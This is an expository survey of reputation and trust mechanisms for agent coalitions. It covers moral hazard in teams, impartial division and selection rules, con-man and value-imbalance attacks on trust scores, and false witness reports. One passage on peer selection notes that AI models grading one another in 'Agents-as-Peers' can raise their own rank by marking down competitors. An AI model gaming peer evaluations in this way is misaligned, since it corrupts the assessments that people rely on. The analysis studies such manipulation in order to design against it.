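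*Bayesian Coalitional Games*, by Ieong and Shoham, defines three other cores, based on whether agents judge an agreement before they receive private information, after they receive it, or after the true state of the world is revealed. If the agents are risk-neutral, linear programming can check whether each core is empty.

Stability in this sense depends on beliefs, so agents may settle into a stable agreement because they underrate someone they have never worked with. They then have little reason to form the coalitions that would correct the mistake.

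### Experiments with simulated software companies

In the main experiments of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, agents form companies that bid for small, medium or large software projects. Each agent is an interface designer, a programmer or a systems engineer. Other agents know its role but not its skill, which ranges from bad to expert. A company is likely to make a large profit only if it has skilled members in different roles.

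Groups of five or ten agents played 500 rounds, negotiating for up to 50 steps before each job. Some groups started with uniform beliefs about skill, and others with misinformed beliefs, where each agent was 70% sure that any given partner had a type other than its true one. The table gives the average reward per round over the last 50 rounds, across 30 runs, as a percentage of what agents earned when they knew everyone's type.

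| How agents valued partners | 5 agents, uniform | 5 agents, misinformed | 10 agents, uniform | 10 agents, misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 50% | 46% | 77% | 74% |
| Treating the most likely type as certain | 92% | 41% | 70% | 55% |
| Counting only the next job | 28% | 35% | 62% | 58% |
| Looking one round ahead | 29% | 27% | 40% | 43% |

VPI (value of perfect information) performed best in every column but one. Treating the most likely type as certain worked very well for five agents with uniform beliefs. The agents settled on an agreement in the Bayesian core in 27 of those 30 runs, but they never did with misinformed beliefs. The ten-agent game has an empty core, so it has no stable agreement.

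The agents earned these rewards without learning much about most of their partners. In the runs with ten agents and misinformed beliefs, VPI agents ended up giving the partner's true type a probability of at most 50% in 82 of the 90 pairings of an agent with a possible partner. They needed to resolve only the uncertainty that affected their choices. A coalition's good performance is therefore poor evidence that its members have accurate scores.

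Agents can apply what they learn about individuals to new tasks. In another experiment, five bandits spent 400 rounds on petty crimes and then 100 rounds on a train robbery, which had an 85% chance of a large haul if the right three worked together. VPI agents earned the most in both phases. If they had scored only whole coalitions, they would have learned little from the petty crimes about which three to choose, because those crimes suited pairs.

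All these results assume that no agent can manipulate the evidence. Agents learn only from what their own coalitions achieve, so no agent can slander another. An agent's type never changes, and a member cannot choose to work less and let its partners take the blame.

### Why a shared result gives weak incentives

A joint result creates a further difficulty when members can choose how hard to work. Holmstrom (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that if members see only the total output and divide all of it among themselves, no rule for dividing it makes efficient effort an equilibrium. Effort is efficient when it maximises output minus the members' combined cost of effort, and it is an equilibrium when nobody gains by changing only their own effort.

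Suppose two members' output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs a member e²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which produces 2 at a combined cost of 1 and leaves a surplus of 1. If they split the output equally, each member receives only half of any extra output it produces, so it chooses an effort of 0.5, and the surplus falls to 0.75.

Neither an unequal split nor any more complicated rule helps. At the efficient point, a member who eases off enough to lower output by a small amount ε also saves about ε in effort. To deter this, the rule must cut that member's pay by at least ε. Nobody can see who eased off, so the rule has to cut both members' pay by ε whenever output falls by ε. But the members divide the whole output, so their combined pay can fall only by ε, not 2ε. With n members, the cuts would have to total nε. Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral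 hazard in teams*, gives a full proof that covers rules with sudden jumps in pay. The proof assumes that output rises smoothly with each member's effort and that members care only about their money and their own effort.

The problem disappears if the members can give up part of the output. Suppose each receives 0.75 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. If one member works fully, the other does best to work fully too, at a cost of 0.5, because any shortfall would forfeit the whole bonus. An outsider keeps the remaining 0.5, and Holmstrom saw running such schemes as a new role for the principal, the party that employs the team. But if neither member works, neither has a reason to start, since reaching 2 alone would cost 2. The outsider also earns most when output falls just short of 2, so it must not be able to influence the result.

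A reputation score that depends only on the group's result has the same limitation as Holmstrom's division rules, because it does not identify which member eased off. Whether his theorem applies depends on where the rewards for a good score come from. If a failure only changes how the members divide a fixed amount of future work, their combined loss is still the lost output, and the score cannot make them all work efficiently. If outside clients respond to a failure by avoiding every member, the combined loss can be much larger. The score then acts like the bonus, but reliable members also lose work because of failures they did not cause.

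Updating the scores by Bayes' rule makes this deterrent weakest for the member with the best record, who loses the least from a joint failure. After the failed program, Ana's trust value falls from 0.86 to 0.83, and Ben's from 0.70 to 0.61. Ben's would have fallen more than Ana's even if she had eased off deliberately.

The theorem has exceptions. Rasmusen (1987) showed that an efficient contract can exist without an outsider if members are risk-averse or wealthy enough. After a shortfall, for example, the members could draw lots, fine everyone but the winner, and give the winner the fines. Total pay would still equal output, but members who dislike risk would work to avoid the draw.

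Another solution is to have teams compete. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* proposes that the team that contributes least pay the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference between their contributions. The payments balance across teams but not within each one, and each member does best by contributing the efficient amount, whatever the others do. In an experiment, this raised contributions almost to the optimum when the researchers set the parameters appropriately.

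### Letting members judge one another

Members often know who did the work even when the client doesn't, but a member asked about itself would have a reason to claim too much. de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008), in *Impartial division of a dollar*, therefore ask each member only how much the *others* deserve relative to one another. They look for a division rule that is impartial, meaning that a member's report cannot change its own share. The rule must also respect consensus, meaning that if some division agrees with all the reports, the rule chooses it.

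For three members, A, B and C, only one rule has both properties. It gives A the share

1 / (1 + C's report of B's share relative to A's + B's report of C's share relative to A's)

and treats B and C in the same way. No other rule is possible because, whatever B and C report, there is exactly one report by A that would make all three agree. In that case A would have to receive the consensus share. Since A's actual report cannot affect A's share, A must receive the same amount whatever it reports.

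Suppose members A, B and C have earned $100 together and contributed in the ratio 50:30:20. With honest reports, they receive $50, $30 and $20. If A instead reports that C deserves three times as much as B, A still gets $50, B gets $17.65, C gets $26.09, and nobody receives the remaining $6.27. With three members, the rule distributes the full amount only when all the reports agree.

With four or more members, many impartial rules respect consensus and always distribute everything. Several members now rate each pair, and the rule combines their ratings, for instance by taking a geometric mean. De Clippel and colleagues then split the money into equal parts, one per member, and assign each part a different "residual" member. For each part, the rule calculates the others' shares without using the residual member's opinion, then gives that member whatever is left. The calculation still takes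 the residual member's claim into account.

For example, four members, A, B, C and D, contribute in the ratio 40:30:20:10 and divide $100 in this way. D, the smallest contributor, falsely reports that A deserves no more than B, and the others report honestly.

| Member | All honest | After D's false report |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40.00 | $37.12 |
| B | $30.00 | $31.72 |
| C | $20.00 | $21.16 |
| D | $10.00 | $10.00 |

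D's lie costs A $2.88 and gains D nothing. Whatever the others report, D gets the same share from an honest report as from any other, so a small favour or grudge could be enough to make it lie. B gains from D's report, so the two could also agree to overrate each other. If members later compete for places, D may benefit from damaging A's standing even though its report doesn't affect its current share. Impartial rules for selecting members have to address this problem separately.

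If the reports are honest, this method can also avoid Holmstrom's result, because pay no longer depends on output alone. When the output of a team of four or more is the sum of its members' efforts, dividing that output in proportion to effort pays each member what it produced. Each member then has a reason to choose the efficient effort, provided its colleagues can see how hard it works and report it.

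### Scores that belong to the group

A client could also stop judging individuals and keep one score for the whole coalition. Jean Tirole, in *A Theory of Collective Reputations with Applications to the Persistence of Corruption* (1993 working paper, published 1996), shows that new members of an organisation may suffer from an "original sin" of their elders long after the elders have left. He also derives the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

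A simplified example shows how a group's bad record can sustain itself. Suppose a member gains 2 by cheating instead of working honestly, and clients detect a cheat 30% of the time and stop hiring that person. If the group has a good record, clients offer its members future work worth 10, so the expected loss from cheating is 3, and members do better by working honestly. If the group has a bad record, clients offer only minor jobs worth 4, so the expected loss is 1.2, and members do better by cheating. The same newcomer would therefore work honestly in the first group and cheat in the second, confirming what clients already believed about each group.

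Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, added random changes in conditions to Tirole's model and found that good and bad reputations both persist. A group can keep a good reputation even after conditions turn against it, and better conditions may not help a group with a bad one.

A collective score also changes who wants to join. An unreliable agent gains most by joining a group with a good record, because it gets the group's score at once and the other members share the consequences when it fails. A reliable agent has reason to stay out of a group with a bad record, even though the group needs reliable members to recover. To protect its score, a successful coalition has to judge applicants individually, so its members take over the work of assessing each agent from the client.

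## Building a good score and then exploiting it

A coalition that admits an agent because of its good record expects the agent to keep behaving the same way. An agent can exploit this expectation by building a high score and then cheating. This can work even when every report about the agent is true, because the reports describe how it behaved while it still had a reason to behave well.

### When exclusion deters betrayal

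Suppose an agent earns b more in each round inside a good coalition than it would outside. It can betray its partners once for a gain of g, for example by taking payment and doing no work, but they will then exclude it for L rounds. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to the agent today. Exclusion therefore costs it

bδ + bδ² + … + bδ^L = bδ(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ),

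and it stays reliable as long as g is no larger than this.

With b = 2 and δ = 0.9, exclusion deters gains of up to about 7.4 if it lasts five rounds, 11.7 if it lasts ten and 18 if it is permanent. A gain of 20 is therefore worth taking even if nobody works with the agent again. For a less patient agent with δ = 0.5, even permanent exclusion deters only gains of up to 2.

The condition is hard to meet when partners leave an agent little profit. In Blankenburg and colleagues' mechanism, contractor B received 2.25 in advance for work that cost it 2, so it earned 0.25 per round by doing the work and could gain an extra 2 by not doing it. At δ = 0.9, permanent exclusion would cost B 2.25, just enough to deter it, but five rounds of exclusion would cost it only 0.92.

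The formula also assumes that partners detect every betrayal. If they detect only half, the expected loss halves. The loss shrinks further if the agent can soon find another coalition as good as the last, or come back under a new identity.

### Patterns that exploit an average

An agent's gain from betrayal usually varies from task to task, but many scores count every task equally. An agent that completes 20 small jobs has a beta score of 21/22, or 0.95. If it then cheats on a job worth a hundred times as much, its score falls only to 21/23, or 0.91. *ReputationPro* (2013) calls this the value imbalance problem and mentions a Californian who cheated victims of more than $300,000 in total.

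An agent can also alternate between good work and betrayal. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, analyse a "con man" that cheats whenever its score reaches a chosen level T, then works honestly until the score returns to T. Under the beta formula, it needs T/(1 − T) successes to make up for each betrayal, which is 4 for a score of 0.8, 9 for 0.9 and 19 for 0.95. This number doesn't rise with past betrayals, so the agent can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

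If all tasks are worth the same, this agent does no more harm than its partners would expect from its score. With a score of 0.8, it delivers four times in five, just like an honest agent whose probability of success is 0.8. But the con man chooses which task to fail. If it delivers four tasks worth 1 each and cheats on one worth 10, its partners receive only 4 of the 14 they expected.

The temptation to cheat grows as an agent approaches the end of its career. In the example with b = 2 and δ = 0.9, an agent has 3.4 to lose when two rounds remain after the current one, 1.8 when one remains, and nothing in its last round. An agent that could gain 3 by cheating in any round would therefore behave well until the second-to-last round and then cheat. If its partners knew when it planned to leave, they could refuse to work with it near the end, so it has a reason to keep the date secret.

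### Attacks on five reputation systems

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested such strategies in a simulated market. They attacked five systems:

- In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases.
- The beta system pools the experience of all buyers.
- TRAVOS also uses the beta formula, but a buyer consults others only when its own experience is too thin, and discounts reporters who have been inaccurate.
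- Yu and Singh's system keeps ignorance about a seller separate from distrust, and buyers find witnesses through referrals.
- In Basic Trunits, a seller must pledge trust units in proportion to the value of each sale. It gains units if it delivers and loses the pledge if it cheats.

Each market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the attack being tested. Sellers made a profit of 25% of the price on an honest sale and kept the whole price when they cheated, so cheating was four times as profitable per sale. Buyers learned the outcome after 14 days and always reported it truthfully, and every buyer could see every report.

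The table gives the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run.

| System | Random cheating | Honest on small sales, cheating on large ones | 45 honest days, then 15 days of cheating | Always cheating under new accounts | Several attacks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% | 5,573% | 6,765% |
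| Beta | 63% | 126% | 59% | 229% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% | 310% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% | 263% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% | 292% | 578% |

Random cheating is the usual test in this field, and four of the five systems passed it. The value imbalance attack is the clearest evidence about manipulation through behavior alone, because the attackers kept their accounts and tried to maintain a good ratio of honest to dishonest sales. It made cheating more profitable than honesty in every system except Basic Trunits, which accounts for the value of each sale. Against the beta system, the attackers sold 80% as much as honest sellers but earned 26% more.

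TRAVOS did worse than the beta system here because of its protection against false reports. Once its buyers had enough experience of a seller, they stopped listening to other buyers' warnings and had to discover for themselves that the seller's behaviour had changed.

In the attack with 15 days of cheating, sellers exploited the delay before buyers noticed, then opened new accounts. The beta system and TRAVOS resisted it because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to unknown ones. Basic Trunits was vulnerable because it gave each new account a starting supply of trust units.

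For the last column, attackers ran different attacks through separate accounts. The unsuccessful accounts lay idle, so the attackers didn't need to know which system they were facing. In all five markets, the attackers made at least 2.9 times as much as honest sellers.

These figures come from one run per system, although Kerr and Cohen say results varied little between runs. They chose the attackers' settings arbitrarily, without trying to optimise them, so a determined cheat might do better. They add that a failed attack does not prove a system secure. Kerr (2013), in *Addressing the Issues of Coalitions and Collusion in Multiagent Systems*, built a more flexible testbed and again found such attacks practical.

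### Why a reputation works at first and then fades

The systems in these tests treat an agent's record as a series of measurements, while game theorists ask what partners should believe about an agent that may be behaving well only to impress them. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) illustrates this with a game in which one long-lived agent meets a new partner in every round. In the version below, the agent can work or shirk, and the partner can commit fully or hold back. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the partner's.

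| | Partner commits | Partner holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Agent shirks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent always gets 1 more by shirking than by working, so in a single round it would shirk, the partner would hold back, and both would get 1. A partner prefers to commit only if it thinks the agent is at least 50% likely to work.

Suppose partners think there is a 1% chance that the agent is a committed type, one that works in every round whatever the payoffs. An ordinary agent can imitate this type. A partner holds back only if it thinks the agent will probably shirk. If the agent works instead and later partners can see this, the probability they assign to the committed type at least doubles. Six such rounds raise that probability from 1% to at least 64%, and every later partner commits.

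An agent that always works will therefore meet at most six partners who hold back. With δ = 0.99, its average payoff is at least 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 1.88 per round. This reasoning, due to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, explains how a small doubt about an agent's type can make it worthwhile for a selfish agent to work and for its partners to trust it.

Reputation works differently if partners see only results, which also depend on luck. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.9 if the agent works and 0.5 if it shirks. If partners knew the agent was selfish, a very patient agent could earn an average payoff of at most 1.75 in any equilibrium. A small chance of a committed type again raises this to nearly 2, measured from the start of the game. But Cripps and colleagues proved that the effect is temporary, because partners will almost surely find out eventually if the agent is selfish.

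To see why, suppose a selfish agent with a good reputation always worked. Partners would expect the same results from it as from a committed type, so a failure would tell them nothing about which type it was. They would treat it just as well after a failure as after a success, and it would have no reason to work. In equilibrium, it must therefore shirk some of the time. Its results then differ slightly from those of a committed type, and after enough rounds the difference reveals it. (This short argument covers equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the agent's current reputation. The full proof covers all equilibria.)

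A reputation can last if partners observe actions perfectly, because a single lapse then exposes the agent. If partners see only noisy results and are already nearly certain about an agent, one failure barely changes their beliefs, so the agent loses almost nothing by lapsing. The beta score has the same weakness once an agent's record is long.

The theorem does not establish how soon a reputation fades, and a patient agent may keep a good one for a long time. It also assumes that the agent's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations should keep renewing uncertainty about types. For example, if a firm's management may change at any time, its partners have a reason to keep watching its latest results.

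### Raising the stakes on a score

A score that determines more of an agent's income gives it a stronger reason to work well, but also a stronger reason to game the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study agents who differ in two ways. An agent's natural action is what it would do if nobody were judging it, and its gaming ability is how cheaply it can improve on that for show. Suppose its score is

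natural action + stakes × gaming ability.

Contractor D has a natural action of 8 and a gaming ability of 0.5, and contractor E has 6 and 2. If the stakes are 1, D scores 8.5 and E scores 8, so the better contractor ranks first. If the stakes rise to 2, E overtakes D by 10 to 9 because E is better at gaming. If both had the same gaming ability, higher stakes would inflate both scores equally and the gap would remain 2.

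In general, higher stakes make the score reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Showing the score to more people can have the same effect, because it raises the stakes. A coalition may therefore learn less from an agent's score once other coalitions also use it.

In a companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik ask how much weight a decision-maker should put on such a score. Suppose natural actions and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The decision-maker corrects for average inflation, and the stakes equal the weight it puts on the score. The table shows the average squared error of the decision-maker's estimate of an agent's natural action.

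| Use of the score | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust it as if nobody gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate the weight until it fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the weight with the smallest error | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Trusting the score completely is no better here than ignoring it. The best policy is to give it less weight than the data seem to justify, because this reduces gaming. The decision-maker must keep the weight at 0.59 even though, once agents have responded to it, the data support 0.74. A centre that sets the rules for everyone might manage this. Rival coalitions would find it harder, because any one of them could choose members more accurately by using the higher weight while the others kept to the lower one.

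Building up ratings can also hurt newcomers. According to *Harvesting Ratings*, the practice makes ratings so uninformative that consumers hesitate to buy from newcomers even when their ratings are good. This discourages firms from entering the market, including high-quality ones.

Frankel and Kartik assume in the companion paper that gaming produces nothing of value. If an agent can raise its score only by doing work that its partners want, higher stakes may leave the partners better off.

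### Competition for partners

*Limited-Trust in Social Network Games* (Murray, Garg and Nagi, 2021) models agents that compete for partners by treating them well. Each agent's trust level is the most it will give up in one interaction to increase the pair's total payoff. Suppose an agent can choose between an outcome that gives it 4 and its partner 2, and one that gives it 3 and its partner 4. It chooses the second if its trust level is at least 1, because it gives up 1 and the total rises from 6 to 7. Agents can invite only a few neighbours per round, and they prefer those with high trust levels.

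In one simulation, the agents were linked in a network based on friendships in a university karate club. Each could invite two neighbours per round and choose a trust level from 0 to 30. When agents chose at random between equally attractive partners, most trust levels rose to 30 and stayed there.

When agents broke ties by a fixed order, trust levels rose and fell in cycles. Agents outbid one another until most reached 30. Those at the bottom of the order then received no invitations despite their generosity, so they dropped to zero. With less competition, the others lowered their levels too, until nearly all were selfish and levels began to rise again. Murray and colleagues prevented many of these drops by keeping five agents at 30 permanently, which raised the average payoff from 26.5 to 26.9.

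The cycles depended on exact ties. When agents had to estimate trust levels from past behaviour, ties did not occur, and most levels stayed between 23 and 30. The average payoff was then about 21% higher than when everyone was selfish.

Competition keeps agents generous only while invitations are scarce. If an agent has five neighbours and can invite only four, they compete for its invitations, but if it can invite all five, they have no reason to be generous and their trust levels fall to zero. In terms of the exclusion condition, a bad reputation does little harm to an agent that will be invited anyway.

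An agent's gain from a better reputation may also come at its rivals' expense. In a network of seven selfish agents, one agent raised its own payoff by over 25% by accepting losses of up to 0.01. The average payoff rose only from 12.012 to 12.014, because the extra invitations that agent received would otherwise have gone to others.

These results show that competition can make a good reputation worth having, but they do not rule out exploiting it later. When trust levels were hidden, agents kept each level for about 100 rounds and chose it assuming that their reputation would come to match it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted agent would otherwise drop its trust level to zero and exploit its neighbours before they noticed.

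### Weights, memory and forgiveness

The simplest answer to value imbalance is to weight each result by the value of the task. After 20 honest jobs worth 1 each and a betrayal worth 100, a beta score weighted this way is 21/122, or 0.17, compared with 0.91 without weighting. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) applies a similar rule to a seller that makes five honest sales of 700 and then cheats on one of 2,000, so the large betrayal lowers the seller's reputation more than a small one would.

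Weighting by value doesn't stop an agent from alternating between honesty and betrayal. To keep a score of 0.8 over a long record, the agent must do $4 of honest business for every $1 it steals. At the profit margin in Kerr and Cohen's market, it would earn $2 on $5 of sales, while an honest seller would earn $1.25. Weighting also makes it hard for agents that have only done small jobs to qualify for large ones.

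A score with a shorter memory responds faster to changes in behavior. Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2014), in *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, note that cheating can persist under totals like eBay's and averages like Amazon's because old ratings carry so much weight. They instead use a moving average, like the one in the book market of Vassileva and colleagues. It gives weight r to the old score and 1 − r to the latest action, which counts as 1 for cooperation and 0 for refusal. If an agent cooperates 100 times and then refuses five times in a row, its plain average falls only to 0.95, but its moving average with r = 0.8 falls from nearly 1 to 0.33.

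The moving average also recovers quickly, rising back above 0.9 after nine good actions. Salehi-Abari and White found the same trade-off in FIRE, a trust model that gives recent results more weight. For a con man who wants a score of 0.8 on FIRE's scale from −1 to 1, a plain average would require nine good acts per betrayal. FIRE requires about eight with the longest memory they tested and between four and five with the shortest.

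Short memory makes scores less accurate for honest agents as well. With r = 0.8, the score of an agent that always has an 80% chance of success has a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.04 for a plain average of 100 results. But partners may not need long records to keep an agent behaving well. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) shows that in a natural class of games, a patient agent can gain from a good reputation even if its partners see only how often it took each action in the last few rounds.

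A score can also fall faster than it rises. In Yu and Singh's model, separate settings control the gain from a success and the loss from a failure. With settings of 0.1 and −0.2, a cheating agent needs 3 good acts to make up for each betrayal, and with 0.025 and −0.35 it needs 18. But the number of good acts needed doesn't grow with repeated betrayals, so an agent that knows the settings can still cheat indefinitely.

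Salehi-Abari and White therefore propose a rule called AER, which makes successes count for less and failures for more after every betrayal. If the weights start at 0.1 for a success and −0.2 for a failure, and change at the rate they used, the con man needs about 4 good acts to recover from the first betrayal, then 7, 14, 29 and 65 for the next four. They prove that no fixed cycle of good acts and betrayals can exploit this rule forever.

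The proof assumes that every failure is a betrayal, but honest agents fail too. An agent with a 95% chance of success averages 19 successes between failures, which is too few to recover from its fourth failure under AER. If it works long enough, its score will fall and stay low even though its reliability has not changed. Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed avoid a similar problem in their moving average by setting a small minimum score, because two agents whose scores reached zero would never cooperate again.

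## False reports about rivals and friends

When a coalition chooses its members by score, the witnesses who supply the reports often want a place too. Contractors who have worked alongside B know better than most how reliable B is, but they bid for the same jobs. A contractor that lowers B's score moves up the ranking without doing better work. A witness that hopes to join a coalition with B has a motive to raise B's score.

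Unfair blame is a report that understates an agent's reliability, and unfair praise is one that overstates it. Both occur in practice. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) describes a study in which employees marked down co-workers who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to inflate the marks of those who were not.

### What a few lies do to an average

Suppose seven witnesses honestly put B's probability of success at 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The mean, the median (the middle report) and the trimmed mean (the average of the five reports left after dropping the highest and lowest) are all 0.70.

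Suppose some witnesses lie as much as they can. In the table, those who blame B report 0, in descending order of their honest figures, starting with the witness at 0.80. Those who praise B report 1, in ascending order, starting with the witness at 0.60.

| False reports | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One report of 0 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Two reports of 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
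| Four reports of 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.23 |
| One report of 1 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two reports of 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Four reports of 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.93 |

False blame moves the mean further than false praise because B is a fairly good agent, so its score has more room to fall than to rise. The trimmed mean drops only one report at each end, so it limits the effect of one liar but not of two on the same side. The median is distorted least until the liars are in the majority, at which point their reports determine it completely.

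A moderate lie does the same damage. If the witness at 0.80 reports 0.55 instead of 0, the median and the trimmed mean still fall to 0.65. An honest witness also reported 0.55, so the false report looks normal.

### Discarding outliers

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska proposed a filter for the beta formula in 2004. The centre pools all the reports into one score, then turns the successes and failures each witness reports into a beta distribution. If the pooled score lies in the extreme tail of a witness's distribution, the centre discards that witness's reports. It recomputes the score and repeats the check until it finds no more reports to discard.

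Suppose the pooled score is 0.8 and each tail contains 1% of the distribution. The filter discards a witness who reports two successes and eight failures, or four and six, but keeps one who reports five and five. If three of seven witnesses gave that last report, while the other four honestly reported eight successes and two failures, B's score would fall from 0.79 to 0.67 and the filter would discard nobody.

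The filter can also exclude honest witnesses. The same cut-off removes a witness who has dealt with B only twice and saw it fail both times. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, one in 25 partners who deal with it twice will see two failures.

### Discounting witnesses who have misled before

In *TRAVOS* (2006), Teacy, Patel and colleagues judge each witness by its past accuracy instead of by how far its reports differ from those of other witnesses. A client records what each witness told it about an agent and how the client's own dealing with that agent then turned out. They first tested the model in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (2005).

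Suppose a witness reports eight successes and two failures for B, which gives a mean of 0.75. The client looks up the earlier occasions on which this witness's report had a mean between 0.6 and 0.8. If seven of the ten dealings that followed went well, the beta distribution for those ten results has 54% of its area between 0.6 and 0.8. TRAVOS takes this as the probability that the witness is accurate, and moves its report towards one half:

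adjusted mean = 0.5 + accuracy × (reported mean − 0.5)

The adjusted mean is 0.64. TRAVOS widens the distribution in the same proportion, so the report counts as about 2.2 successes and 0.8 failures instead of eight and two. If only two of the ten earlier dealings had gone well, the accuracy would be below 1% and the report would have almost no weight.

Widening the distribution matters because a liar can invent any number of dealings. Teacy and colleagues give an example in which about 800 dealings give an agent a score of 0.66. A single witness who claims 10,000 more, half of them failures, would lower that score to 0.51 if the reports were simply added together.

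One experiment compared TRAVOS with the outlier filter in a simulated market of 101 agents, whose probabilities of success ranged from 0 to 1. The client had no experience of these agents and relied on reports from 20 witnesses. Liars reported the reverse of what they had seen, turning 0.9 into 0.1. TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the filter whenever there were liars, and it improved as the client gained experience of the witnesses, while the filter did not. With half the witnesses lying, both did better than guessing 0.5 for every agent. When all of them lied, both did worse than guessing, although TRAVOS did less badly.

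Learning about witnesses takes time, though. In another test, the client combined the reports with its own experience of the agents. When half the witnesses lied and the client had only ten earlier dealings to judge each witness by, its estimates were temporarily worse than those based on its own experience alone. The problem disappeared with 20 earlier dealings.

TRAVOS is also better suited to catching unfair praise than unfair blame. If a witness praises a bad agent, the client hires the agent, sees it fail and lowers the witness's accuracy rating. If C slanders B and the client believes it, the client hires someone else and never sees B's work, so the lie never counts against C. C can also keep a high accuracy rating by reporting accurately on everyone except B. The simulated liars were easier to detect because they misreported every agent.

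### How many witnesses to ask

Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, assume that the client cannot tell which witnesses lie but knows how many do. Each witness rates an agent simply as good or bad, and liars always give the opposite of their true opinion. The client picks q witnesses at random and follows the majority. If N witnesses include l liars, the probability that more than half of those it asks are honest is

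sum over i > q/2 of C(N − l, i) × C(l, q − i) / C(N, q),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b witnesses from a. The client uses the smallest q for which this probability reaches its target.

In a large population, each witness the client picks is honest with a fixed probability, whoever else it has picked. If 30% are liars, the majority of five witnesses is honest with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84.

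The table gives the same probability for other cases.

| Liars in the population | 1 witness | 5 witnesses | 11 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Asking two more witnesses makes an honest majority more likely if fewer than half of all witnesses are liars, and less likely if more than half are. In the second case, the client does better to ask one witness or none. When liars are in the minority, an honest majority is slightly more likely in a small population than the table shows, because the client cannot pick the same liar twice. For example, if 12 of 40 witnesses are liars, asking 11 is enough for a 95% chance of an honest majority.

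In simulations with 40 witnesses and a 95% target, the quality of the chosen agents held steady until about 16 of the witnesses were liars. Quality fell when the client underestimated the number of liars and so asked too few witnesses.

### Honest majorities and shared experience

The outlier filter and the rule for choosing q both depend on an honest majority among the witnesses who report on a particular agent, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority overall. Suppose only 30% of all agents compete with B, but 60% of the agents who have worked with B are competitors, because they are in the same trade. If every competitor lies about B, a client that asks 11 of B's former colleagues gets an honest majority only about a quarter of the time. Teacy and colleagues point to a worse case, in which nobody has dealt with an agent and the only witnesses who come forward have a reason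 to lie. A single agent that controls many witnesses can also create a dishonest majority.

All three methods assume that honest witnesses have roughly the same experience of an agent. Teacy and colleagues explicitly require an agent to behave the same way towards everyone. But B may put its best workers on jobs for a client that hires it every month and send trainees to everyone else. The occasional clients then report failures truthfully but look like outliers, so a newcomer loses the reports that would best predict how B will treat it. The same problem arises with coalition partners, since two agents may work well together while each works badly with a third.

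### Choosing members by mutual nomination

Another approach is to remove the motive for lying. Suppose A, B and C compete for one place, and the agent with the most nominations wins. A nominates B and C, who nominate each other. B and C are tied with two nominations each, so each has an even chance of winning. C can win outright by withdrawing its nomination of B, even if it thinks B deserves the place.

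Forbidding agents to nominate themselves does not remove their incentive to mark down rivals. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), AI models answer questions and grade one another's answers. The paper leaves out each model's grades for itself but acknowledges that a model can still improve its rank by marking down competitors. The selection rule has to be impartial, like the division rules of de Clippel and colleagues, so that an agent's report cannot change its own chance of selection.

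*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies rules that choose exactly k of n agents. Each agent can nominate any number of others and cares only about being chosen itself. The aim is to choose a group with as many total nominations as possible.

No impartial rule without randomness can guarantee any fixed share, however small, of the highest possible total of nominations. In the smallest case, two agents compete for one place. Suppose they nominate each other and the rule picks agent 1. If agent 2 withdraws its nomination, the rule must still reject agent 2, because an agent's own report cannot change its chances under an impartial rule. Agent 1 therefore gets the place with no nominations, although agent 2 has one.

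More places do not help, even if the rule leaves out only one agent. Take three agents and two places, and suppose the rule leaves out agent 3 when nobody nominates anyone. Now consider the four cases in which agents 1 and 2 each either nominate agent 3 or stay silent:

- In the three cases where agent 3 has a nomination, it is the only agent with one, so any rule with a guarantee must choose it. It therefore gets a place in three of the four cases.
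- Agent 1's nomination cannot affect its own place, so the cases in which it gets one come in pairs. It gets a place in an even number of cases, and so does agent 2.
- The total number of places over the four cases is therefore odd. But two places in each of four cases make eight, which is even.

So no such rule exists. The proof for larger groups uses the same counting argument.

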